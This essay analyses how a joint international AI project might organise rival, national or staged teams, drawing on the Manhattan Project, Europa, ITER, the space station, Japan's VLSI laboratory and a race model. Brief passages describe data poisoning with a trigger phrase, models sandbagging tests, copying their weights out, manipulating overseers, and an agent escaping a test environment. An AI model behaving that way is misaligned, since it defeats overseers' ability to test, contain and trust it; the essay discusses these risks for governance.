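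This is strong evidence for keeping a second approach alive, but the gun and implosion groups were not competing teams in the sense used here, because they belonged to one laboratory whose director could move people between them. Staff from all groups heard about each other's work at a weekly colloquium. Lenfle concludes that parallel work needs a powerful management with a view of the whole project. A separate gun laboratory, with its own funding and reputation at stake, would have had reasons to dispute the measurements and hold on to its staff. Even Oppenheimer was careful, telling Groves that for a month the laboratory should be able to resume the abandoned work with no more than a month's delay.

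Integration did put the backup, implosion, at risk. William "Deke" Parsons, a naval officer who directed the gun work, gave implosion a low priority and did not get along with Seth Neddermeyer, the physicist running the early tests. Implosion's prospects improved after the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943 and suggested a much faster version. Oppenheimer then put the chemist George Kistiakowsky in charge of perfecting it. A project with one team could give a minority approach its own leader and budget, so that the survival of that approach does not depend on the people whose work it might replace.

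The Manhattan Project's uranium work provides a better argument for a separate organisation. The project had rejected thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate uranium isotopes, as less promising than other methods. The physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it independently for the Navy. In June 1944, when the other methods were in trouble, Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's process as a first step. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant, and from early 1945 its slightly enriched uranium fed the larger plants. Lenfle thinks that combining the processes very probably saved the uranium route to the bomb. The project benefited from work that its own leaders had declined to fund, though it took a central authority to combine the processes.

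The Manhattan Project is only one case, and writers on parallel development chose it as an example because it succeeded. It also had a nearly unlimited wartime budget. Governments that form a joint AI project partly to share its cost may be less willing to pay for methods they expect to discard.

### The same proofs from two laboratories

Twice in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each solved the same famous problem at almost the same time. The October result concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a computer must set each of *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each with three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method for solving it takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so each added variable multiplies the work. Much of computer science relied on the hypothesis because it implied that many other problems were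 hard too.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis with a faster method. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model found the core algorithm on 16 October and describes the two results as independent. The model worked without human input and produced 14 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write.

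In November the companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) by comparing two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. Computers can work out one of them, the determinant, in a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. The other, the permanent, has the same formula without the minus signs, but the new proofs show that it can't be computed as efficiently. The companies published about four hours apart, and their proofs shared some ideas but differed at key steps, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

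The duplicated searches may have cost very little. Anthropic's 14 million tokens would cost $700 at an assumed $50 per million. The expensive part was building two models that could make such discoveries. A joint project could avoid most of that cost by training one model and letting two groups use it separately, though both groups would then share the model's blind spots. A single model can still produce some variety. When a mathematician at Anthropic gave its Mythos model a geometry problem that OpenAI had already solved, Mythos sometimes found OpenAI's argument and sometimes a different one.

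Independent confirmation added little in these cases, because both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement was the intended one, but Szeider did this for OpenAI's October result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* without a rival proof. A second team would be more useful for questions that no computer can check, such as whether a model will behave well after release.

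A second proof can still be useful for its ideas. But some of the quickest improvements to the October result came from outsiders who could read what OpenAI had published. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). If two teams in a joint project hid their work from each other until a final comparison, they would delay that kind of help.

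The second laboratory also didn't save much time, since the world would have had both results within about a day anyway. Such close finishes suggest that the two companies' methods and models had reached a similar stage, which puts them some way down the table of shared assumptions. But both companies succeeded in these cases, which makes duplication look more wasteful than it is. A second laboratory matters most when the other one fails, as DeepMind's weaker result on matrix multiplication illustrates.

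### Approaches, duplicate teams and contests

The phrase "competing teams" can describe three arrangements. Diversity means trying different approaches, as Los Alamos did with the gun and implosion bomb designs. Duplication means giving two teams the same task, whether or not their approaches differ. CERN does this with ATLAS and CMS, two detectors that separate groups of physicists run at the same accelerator. In a contest, a team's reward depends on beating the other.

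Varied approaches, duplicated work and rivalry can each exist without the others. A single team can explore several approaches, and a project can pay two teams equally to answer the same question. It can also run a contest among teams that all use the same method, but this gives little protection if that method fails.

The US military used contests with a prize for the F-22 and F-35 fighters. It paid for rival full-scale prototypes, compared them and took one design into production. The savings in Nelson's example, however, come from testing several designs before paying to finish one, so they do not depend on a prize. They would be the same if one company built all the prototypes and every engineer kept their job. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969), as quoted by Lenfle, mentions greater effort through competition only as a possible indirect benefit.

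A prize may make people work harder, but it also gives them reasons to keep secrets and argue over credit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The night before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a related problem widely seen as a step towards it. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster then made allegations against OpenAI, which denies having seen his unpublished work. Both sides had built on an approach that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed, and they could have shared their work if no credit had been at stake.

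Teams in a joint project could end up competing without leaders announcing a contest. If only one design can get the large training run, researchers will see that run as the prize, even if their contracts guarantee equal pay. Leaders could make losing matter less by combining designs, as Groves did with the uranium plants, so that the second-placed team's best methods could still be used in the final model.

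## The case for national teams

Supporters of national teams argue that governments will pay for, staff and trust a joint project only if each runs a visible part of it. If there is one shared laboratory, most ministers will have to defend contributing to a facility in another country. A national team creates jobs and contracts and trains specialists at home.

The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, divide the construction work among themselves partly for these reasons. Each member makes components in its own factories, which develops its industry and trains its specialists. Bernard Bigot described this system in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* (2015), just after he became ITER's director-general. He thought its disadvantages outweighed its benefits.

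National teams also suit the way governments handle secrets. Each government vets its own citizens, even within NATO, so a national team could start work with people its government had already cleared. A mixed team requires governments to accept each other's vetting. The US accepted British vetting for the British mission to Los Alamos, and so admitted the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. A spy in a national team could still leak his own country's share of the work, but he would have less access to everyone else's.

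States may also fear depending on another country's experts. British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped the US government from sharing nuclear secrets, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. A member with its own AI team could judge the project's claims for itself, and would keep some expertise if the project broke up.

Finally, supporters expect mutual suspicion to make people check carefully. A Chinese team examining an American model would search hard for hidden behaviour, because China could suffer if the team missed it. But suspicion also produces false alarms, and a government that is behind in AI gains from any finding that delays the country ahead. The accused team would therefore need to be able to repeat the tests.

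### Parts or rival versions

National teams could each build one part of a shared system, or each build a rival version of the whole. Adding states makes a shared system less likely to be finished on time, but makes it more likely that at least one rival version will be. If each state has a 90 per cent chance of delivering working technology on time, and failures are independent, the chance that three states all deliver their parts is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73 per cent. With seven states it is 48 per cent. If three states instead build complete versions, the chance that at least one is ready is 99.9 per cent.

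Parts built by different teams also have to fit together. With *n* teams, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might need to agree on something, which is 3 pairs for three teams and 21 for seven. Teams that build rival versions avoid this problem, but each state then has to pay for a full frontier effort. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues judge the investment too large for any single European government. A project with a dozen members might therefore contain two or three national versions, and the other members would have to join one of those.

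### Europa and Ariane

In 1962 six European countries signed a convention to create the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), with Australia as an associate member. They wanted a rocket that could put satellites into orbit without American help. Their rocket, Europa, had a British first stage, a French second stage and a West German third stage, as SpaceNews recounts. The British stage, Blue Streak, was a missile that Britain had cancelled as a weapon.

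Between 1964 and 1966 ELDO flew Blue Streak five times without working upper stages, and four flights succeeded. The next six flights combined stages from two or three countries, and all six failed. The German stage exploded on its first flight and did not start on its second. It worked on its third, but the cover around the satellite failed to come off. Some of these failures would probably have happened in any organisation, because the upper stages were new, whereas Blue Streak had been through years of development.

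The last flight is better evidence against the way ELDO divided the work. Europa 2 took off from French Guiana on 5 November 1971 and exploded after two and a half minutes. Investigators traced the failure to the unit that measured the rocket's motion, according to *Europa 2*, a history by the French space agency CNES. Badenoch explains in *Europe goes up with a bang* that the inquiry found the main problem was how the teams had joined the parts. The British company Marconi supplied guidance and control units but gave no further information about them. The German engineers who installed them in the third stage did not know how they worked and took no responsibility for them.

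National stages did not keep governments committed either. Britain threatened to withdraw in the mid-1960s and won concessions, according to *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000). Britain and Italy left the project in 1969, and France and Germany paid for 90 per cent of Europa 2, according to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info. In April 1973 France and Germany abandoned Europa 2 for a more ambitious rocket that never flew, though its first stage became the basis for Ariane's.

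Ariane was also a European rocket with parts from several countries, but France paid for more than half of it and CNES managed the programme. The French company Aérospatiale was responsible for assembling it. CNES could instruct suppliers through contracts, whereas ELDO had often needed to persuade governments. Ariane 1 first flew on 24 December 1979, and nine of its eleven flights succeeded. Central management does not fully explain this success, because French engineers had also learned from Europa and from a smaller rocket of their own.

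### ITER

ITER's seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US. Europe pays 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the others 9.1 per cent each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The members deliver nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings. Each member has a "domestic agency" that hires the manufacturers and is legally independent of the central ITER Organization. The central staff write the specifications, assemble the reactor and are responsible for its safety, but for years they had no authority over the agencies.

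The reactor's vacuum vessel is a ring-shaped steel chamber made of nine 440-tonne sectors that must fit together to within a few millimetres. The members assigned seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. The manufacturers used different techniques and margins of error, and each had to build its own trial pieces. A change to one component often required changes to others, so the central staff, the agencies and the suppliers negotiated almost endlessly. Bigot put the cost of this at tens of millions of euros by 2015.

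In 2013 a team led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, assessed ITER's management, as the ITER agreement required. The team recommended new leadership, fewer senior managers and a realistic schedule, among other changes (Fusion Power Associates, *ITER Council Focuses on Management*, 2014). The summary warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control" (Physics Today, *Turmoil at ITER continues*, 2014). An Indian team had raised many of the same problems two years earlier.

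Nationality affected the central staff too. Each deputy director ran a large department and also represented the member that had sent them. Osamu Motojima, then director-general, said that political pressure had sometimes kept him from appointing the best candidate regardless of nationality. The chairman of ITER's council replied that Motojima had always had the power to do so but had not always resisted the pressure.

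Bigot accepted the job in 2015 on condition that he had authority over the whole project. The agencies stayed legally separate, but their heads sat with the central managers on a board that met at least monthly. Teams of 20 to 50 people from the agencies and the central staff took over technical problems. Bigot also asked for a reserve fund he could spend quickly. More than 50 experts from four agencies, the central staff and the manufacturers later met in Korea to discuss the vacuum vessel, according to the ITER Organization's *Vacuum Vessel Project Team meets in Korea*. ITER thus kept national payrolls and contracts but moved its engineering towards an integrated team.

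The members also moved two of Europe's sectors to South Korea in 2016. Korea delivered the last of its four sectors in November 2024, and Europe delivered the last of its five in autumn 2026, 16 years after starting work, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The head of the European agency said his teams had built on lessons from Korea, so the second supplier had some value. But workers still had to smooth misaligned surfaces before welding the sectors together, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*.

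ITER's managers expected in 2011 that the reactor would start in 2019, and by 2016 they expected 2025. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that under the plan announced in 2024, the reactor will start in 2034 and first use its full fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, in 2039. The pandemic, cracked cooling pipes and a halt ordered by the French nuclear regulator all contributed to the latest delay, so the division between countries explains only part of it.

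Assembly has since gone well. Workers installed the sixth of nine reactor modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November 2026 and expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027, as Xinhua reports in *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). This progress is consistent with Bigot's reforms having worked, but the sixth module was early relative to a schedule that managers had recently extended by almost a decade.

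ITER also complicates the claim that governments pay for what they can see. Each government can see its own factories but can't easily see the project's total cost. Pietro Barabaschi, Bigot's successor, declined to give a total in 2024 because contributions in kind made it too complex. Work at home did not guarantee support either. The US left in 1998 over the cost and rejoined in 2003, and in 2014 a senior senator threatened to cancel the American contribution for the 2015 budget year. Russia, meanwhile, has stayed in the project despite EU sanctions, and Europe still relies on Russian expertise and technology, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). Mutual dependence helped hold ITER together, although one of the reasons for having national teams is to avoid dependence.

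### The International Space Station

The International Space Station is a more encouraging precedent. The US, Russia, Canada, Japan and eleven European countries signed its governing agreement in January 1998. Russia launched the first module that November. Two weeks later, American astronauts attached a US module to it in orbit, although engineers had never connected the two on the ground. Crews have lived on the station continuously since November 2000. Canada added a robotic arm in 2001, and Europe and Japan added laboratories in 2008.

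Each module of the International Space Station is a sealed room that its builders can test before launch. Modules connect at hatches, with agreed dimensions and connections for power, data and air. Partners keep control of what they supply, while NASA leads in coordinating the whole station. A broken experiment in the European laboratory therefore need not stop work in the Japanese one.

The partners still depend on each other for some essentials. Russian engines have provided much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply most of its power. When Russia ran short of money in the 1990s, the living quarters it was building for the station arrived more than two years late, and the other partners had to wait. NASA paid for a backup propulsion module in case the Russian one never came. The station works well, but it was late and cost more than $100 billion.

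### Why the results differed

The station's modules are easier to build separately than the sectors of ITER's vessel, which must be welded into one chamber. But this difference cannot explain Europa's failure, because a rocket's stages also connect at only a few places. The American Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, had three stages from three companies and a guidance unit from a fourth, and all 13 that flew reached orbit. NASA controlled the design and the connections between the parts, and could demand any information it needed, whereas nobody at ELDO had comparable power over Marconi and the German team.

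Rules about who gets the contracts can weaken such control. Under proportional return, a member's firms receive work roughly in proportion to what their government pays. The European Space Agency, which replaced ELDO in 1975, measures this with a ratio:

*r* = share of contracts received / share of budget paid

A country that pays 20 per cent of the budget and receives 15 per cent of the contracts has a ratio of 0.75, and will probably ask for more work. Suppose a joint AI project spent its whole $10 billion budget on contracts and guaranteed every member a ratio of 0.9. A member paying $1 billion would have to receive $900 million in contracts. If that member's firms charged 20 per cent more than the best suppliers, the project could have bought the same work for $750 million, so the guarantee would cost it $150 million.

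Ariane succeeded under proportional return, so the rule need not ruin a project. It probably does less harm when a lead organisation designs the system first and then finds suitable work for each country. However, *The Europa syndrome* describes how the first uprated Ariane 5 was lost in December 2002 after a fault in the main engine's nozzle. A Swedish firm had built the nozzle for a German subcontractor of a French company, to specifications set by two space agencies and an industrial architect. Investigators named these layers of delegated responsibility as the root cause.

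### Whether an AI model divides

Countries cannot divide a large AI model between them the way they can divide a space station. The model is a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Nobody decides in advance what those numbers mean. Training adjusts every layer to reduce errors in the final output, so each layer adapts to what its neighbours produce. If France trained the first half of a model and Germany trained the second half separately, the German half could not use the French half's output. Nobody knows how to write a specification that would make the two halves fit.

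Some models contain "experts", groups of weights that process only some of the input, but developers normally train all the experts together, and that training determines what each one does. Researchers have also trained copies of a model on different subjects and then merged them. The copies usually have to start from the same partly trained model, so someone has to build that model first.

The work around the model is easier to share out.

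| Part of the work | What a national team could do | What members would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect and clean material in its own languages | The final mixture, and checks for planted material |
| Data centres | Build, power and run them at home | Compatible chips, networks and software |
| Evaluation | Write its own tests and run them on the model | Access to the model, and which results stop a release |
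| Security | Vet staff and guard buildings | A minimum standard for every site that holds the weights |
| Design and training code | Test ideas in small runs | Almost everything in the final version |
| Large training run | Supply machines and operators | One set of decisions, often at short notice |

Data centres in different countries can even work on one training run. Suppose two of them each hold a copy of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight. Sending a full copy over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging copies after every step would more than double the length of the run, but exchanging them every 500 steps would add only about 0.3 per cent. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that DiLoCo, a method of this kind, could match ordinary training on small models of up to 400 million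 weights.

A state could tamper with the training data it supplies, so data is harder to divide among national teams than it looks. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A state that supplied billions of documents could hide far more than 250 among them. The other members would need to inspect its data closely, and their suspicion would be useful for that task.

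Juijn and colleagues propose a similar division for Europe, with researchers in a single "talent hub" and one to five separate data centres. This could also make proportional return less damaging, because compute is a large share of the cost and several countries can host it. However, a country that hosts a data centre learns how to run one and may learn little about training a frontier model. Hosting would therefore do more for a finance ministry that wants money spent at home than for a government that wants its own experts. That government would have to place people in the central team or build a rival version of it.

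### Rivals in the same project

The main objection to rival national teams is that they would bring the race between states into the project. An American team and a Chinese team would each want its own model to be chosen for the large training run. Each would answer to a government with military and commercial reasons to be first, and would probably have more to lose than a mixed team competing for the same run.

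Supporters reply that these states would compete anyway, and that inside a project they could at least see each other's progress. Governments that don't know how far a rival has got may prepare for the worst. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the US expanded its own programme. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet force was very small. Regular visits to each other's data centres might prevent a similar mistake about AI, although a team that learned it was behind might also take more risks to catch up.

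Belonging to the same project does not by itself let rivals see each other's work. The German engineers worked on the same rocket as Marconi but did not know what they were installing. The founding agreement would have to give each team the right to inspect the others' ongoing training runs. Governments that chose national teams to protect their secrets might refuse to sign it.

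## The case for separate research and a single training effort

Supporters of a staged structure argue that teams should work separately at first and merge before the large training run. They think disagreement between teams helps most early on, when failed experiments waste few resources. They consider a single staff more useful for the large run, which needs one set of decisions and produces the weights that thieves would most like to steal. Nelson's plan for fighter prototypes had the same two stages.

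Staging might also suit governments that want their own experts. A national team could spend a year or two on research at home and then send its people into the joint training effort, without its government paying for a frontier training run. However, the plan works only if teams that have spent years on rival designs agree to drop most of them, and nothing dangerous happens before they do.

### Proposals that separate research from scaling

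None of the main proposals sets out the whole sequence in detail, but several include part of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a project run by the US government alone. For safety research only, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving each line of work its own team, because it is unclear which lines, if any, will yield results. One team might work on Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results and could merge if one direction looked particularly promising.

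Brundage proposes that companies first test each other's systems, then concentrate their compute, engineers and secret methods on one system or a few. He expects the testing to move them towards merging, because some designs and teams will do better than others. He also notes that companies' publications fairly often surprise their competitors, which suggests that their discoveries only partly overlap and that the companies would gain from combining them. This is also a reason to keep teams apart beforehand, since teams that had always shared their work would have less to teach each other.

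In the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, outside programmes would pass their ideas to an in-house team. A programme director would spend three months refining and defending a plan before work began. Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if only about a tenth of the programmes met their goals, provided the successes were large enough. The in-house team would combine ideas from many contributors, who could stay at their universities and firms. This avoids merging rival staffs, but the in-house engineers would have to learn many of the methods second-hand.

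Under Forethought's plan, a project could hire three companies for research and keep one for the large training run. The draft treaty lists the choice of laboratory as a major decision, which the US could not make alone. The project would own the intellectual property from the work it paid for, so a company that was dropped could not legally withhold the methods it had developed under its contract.

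### Rival chip makers in one laboratory

In 1975 Japanese politicians feared that IBM would soon sell a computer built on very-large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, chips with many more components than existing ones. Leaders of the ruling party wanted Japan's computer makers to respond together. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) reports that the companies disliked the idea but wanted the subsidies. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba began a four-year joint project in March 1976. It cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which the government lent 30 billion interest-free.

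The companies argued for half a year over where to put the joint laboratory, and settled on a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. About 100 researchers worked there, most of them on secondment from the five companies. Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a government laboratory, directed six teams. Three worked on microfabrication, mainly lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon. Researchers from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba each led one of these three. The other teams studied silicon crystals, processing and testing. Tarui's rule was that no team should be drawn entirely from one company, although most of the Toshiba-led team came from Toshiba.

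Chip makers printed patterns with light, but many engineers expected to need electron beams for finer lines. The lithography teams built three kinds of electron-beam machine. According to SHMJ, an online museum of Japan's semiconductor industry, one swept the beam across the surface line by line, another changed the beam's shape to fit the pattern, and the third used a different electron source, called a field emission gun.

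The teams pursued different methods but shared their results. About 40 researchers met once or twice a month to discuss recent work, and every Saturday the teams opened their rooms to each other. The managers also chose some problems that affected all six teams, such as the warping of silicon wafers. Masato Nebashi, the project's managing director, drank whisky with the researchers so often that one participant described it as his way of managing.

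Choosing the research topics took about a year, and Nebashi said the discussions looked like a quarrel. SHMJ's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* reports that Tarui later credited the project's success partly to choosing basic problems common to all five companies. Work closer to products went to two other laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba. The staff of these two laboratories were scattered among company sites and exchanged little information.

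By 1980 the electron-beam machines could draw lines a micrometre wide or less. The project had applied for more than 1,000 patents, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Researchers from different companies were joint inventors in 16 per cent of the applications. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment had fallen from between 70 and 80 per cent to about 50 per cent. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, calls the project an exceptional success and reports that Japanese companies held 53 per cent of the world chip market in 1989. However, he also credits their quality control and heavy investment, and some company insiders said that only the equipment makers had benefited from the project.

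The project's main technical prediction, that chip makers would need electron beams for production in the 1980s, was wrong because optical lithography kept improving. All three lithography teams had relied on that prediction, so having three teams gave no protection against the error. Their machines proved useful for making masks, the templates through which optical machines print. The project had also paid for a prototype of an optical machine, later called a stepper, which prints one chip at a time. According to SHMJ's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*, Shoichiro Yoshida, who worked on the prototype and later became president of Nikon, called the company's success in the world market a gift from this work. The project's most valuable lithography work may therefore have been the optical prototype, which was a hedge against the main prediction being wrong.

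The VLSI project is good evidence that rivals can do research side by side, but it did not test a merger. The five companies shared basic research and separated as they came closer to products, whereas a staged AI project would do the reverse. The laboratory also did not have to choose between its electron-beam machines. When it closed, the companies divided the equipment and every researcher went back to their employer. Sigurdson notes that some participants had hoped for a second stage, but American complaints about unfair subsidies and the progress of optical lithography weakened the case for one.

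Samuels (1987), in *Research Collaboration in Japan*, would expect direct competitors to combine only their most basic research, because they have more to lose by sharing as the work nears the market. Companies showed this reluctance at SEMATECH, a consortium that American chip makers and the US government launched in 1987. In its second year, SEMATECH turned from joint work on manufacturing processes to projects with equipment suppliers. According to Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, the main reason was that members did not want to share processes critical to their success in the market.

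A joint AI project could reduce this reluctance by giving every member a share of the final model's profits. That would work best if members had no other frontier AI business. In Brundage's version, private firms continue alongside the project, so they would have much the same reason as the chip makers to keep their best methods to themselves.

### Choosing what to merge on

The project's leaders would have to choose a design before anyone had trained it at full size. They could compare the candidates in smaller runs, but the scores would be partly luck. Suppose one design is truly better than another by *d*, and the test's error on each design follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, the chance that the better design scores higher is

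*P* = Φ(*d* / (σ√2))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The chance is 64 per cent if *d* is half of σ, 76 per cent if they are equal and 92 per cent if *d* is twice σ. Wrong choices between close designs would therefore be common, but they would do little harm. Running each test four times and averaging the scores would halve σ, which would raise a 76 per cent chance to 92 per cent.

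Small test runs are biased against algorithms whose benefits appear only at scale, and repeating the tests does not correct this. The finalists would need runs large enough to remove the bias, and those runs might themselves produce dangerous models.

Evidence about safety would be weaker still. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is below a set level, before training starts. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately underperform. If the safety arguments are vague, judges may rely on the capability scores because they are more precise.

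The proposals also differ on who should decide. Hastings-Woodhouse favours a board of technical experts, which would need a supermajority to let a run begin. Petropoulos and colleagues would leave the most important decisions to representatives of the member countries, with advice from an independent board on scaling and deployment. Brundage worries that a member with a secret AI project could vote to slow the joint one. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no stake in a particular company or country.

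A supermajority rule works better for deciding whether to start a training run than for choosing among several designs. If three designs get 45, 30 and 25 per cent of the votes, none has a two-thirds majority, and a run-off between the top two might not produce one either. The project could choose the design by simple majority and then require a supermajority to approve its safety case. A cautious minority could still block a run it thought unsafe, but it could not impose its favourite design.

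Leaders could also combine the best parts of several designs, which would give every team some of the credit. But methods that work well separately may not work together, and the safety evidence for the original designs may not apply to the combined one, so the project would have to test it before the large run.

The VLSI researchers all had employers to return to, and no team's method had lost. In an AI project, the engineers whose method lost would be among the few people able to help with the large training run. They could join it, review it, or stay in a small group that maintains their approach in case the run fails. Oppenheimer could move the plutonium-gun staff quickly because they worked for his laboratory. A project whose staff were on contractors' or national payrolls would have to agree on the transfers in advance. If researchers knew before the comparison that they would keep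 their jobs, they would have less reason to dispute the result.

How leaders set up the comparison could also encourage racing. If the project gave the large run to the first team to reach a target, a team could win it by skipping a two-month safety check. A fixed comparison date would remove the reward for finishing first, but a team could still skip the check and spend the time raising its score. The project would therefore have to disqualify any design that had not completed its checks. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants junior staff to be able to halt a training run immediately if they suspect serious danger. Their team would lose time if they did this during a contest, so the project would need to extend the deadline for everyone.

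### Whether research is the safe stage

Brundage calls scaling up the most dangerous step in his plan, but he expects capabilities to keep improving before then. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful model could cause harm during training by copying its weights to outside machines or manipulating its overseers. A finished model could also be stolen or misused, even if the project used it only internally. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment.

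Better algorithms can make even small training runs dangerous. Companies track this with "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra chips. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse reports, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a team that never used more chips in its training runs would pass these thresholds after about 5, 9 and 12 months. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that a research team with a modest share of a joint project's compute could also train its own frontier model.

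AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which makes the research harder to supervise. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a thirtyfold speed-up, which could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. She proposes that the project set a hard limit on the speed-up and that its board decide how much authority AI systems may have. If three research teams each used their own AI agents, the project would have to find enough experts to supervise all three. A team that was behind would also have a strong reason to ask for a higher limit.

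Supporters of staging could tie the merger to what models can do instead of the size of the training run. For example, the teams might merge as soon as any team's model could do most of that team's research. But new abilities can appear without warning, and a project founded in late 2026 would start with models that already do much of this research, so its separate stage might last only a few months or not happen at all.

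The project could instead keep the research separate but put all the teams under common security from the first day. One group would guard all the teams' weights, monitor their AI agents and have the power to stop any experiment. The Kawasaki laboratory had a similar arrangement, with rival methods in one building under one director. Mixed-nationality teams could probably accept common security, but national teams would find it harder because a foreign official could switch off machines in their own country.

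## Whether rivalry inside the project brings the race back

Common security would limit what separate teams can do during research, but each team would still want to win the large training run. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger of Western developers to reduce racing, though maybe not by much, partly because teams inside the merged project could still race each other.

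Hadshar and Davidson add that rivalry can reward safety. A developer may look for faults in a competitor's system, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build a safer product because customers want one. They had rival companies in mind, and some of these incentives would work better than others among teams in one project. Teams would have as much reason as companies to look for faults in each other's systems, and probably better access to them. But safety research would help a team's reputation only if the project's leaders gave credit for it. A safer product wins customers only if they can tell it is safer. Here the main customer would be the leaders who choose the design, and they might not be able to tell while safety cases are still incomplete.

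### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams give up to stay ahead in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

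A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − *D*. By staying behind, the follower expects (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the follower. By cutting just enough precautions to overtake, it expects almost *s* − *D*. It therefore stays behind if

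(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses the highest level that does not tempt the follower to overtake:

*s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at *e* = 1, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. At *e* = 0.5 the risk is 60 per cent, and at *e* = 0.2 the leader can be completely safe, so the risk is zero. Halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead.

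These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, even slight enmity between two equally capable teams makes disaster certain, because neither has a lead. That is hard to believe of two groups with the same employer. The model is more useful for showing what the project's leaders can change. They may not be able to keep one team comfortably ahead, but they have some control over how much the other team loses.

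### More teams and more information

To compare races of different sizes, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with *µ* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
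| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

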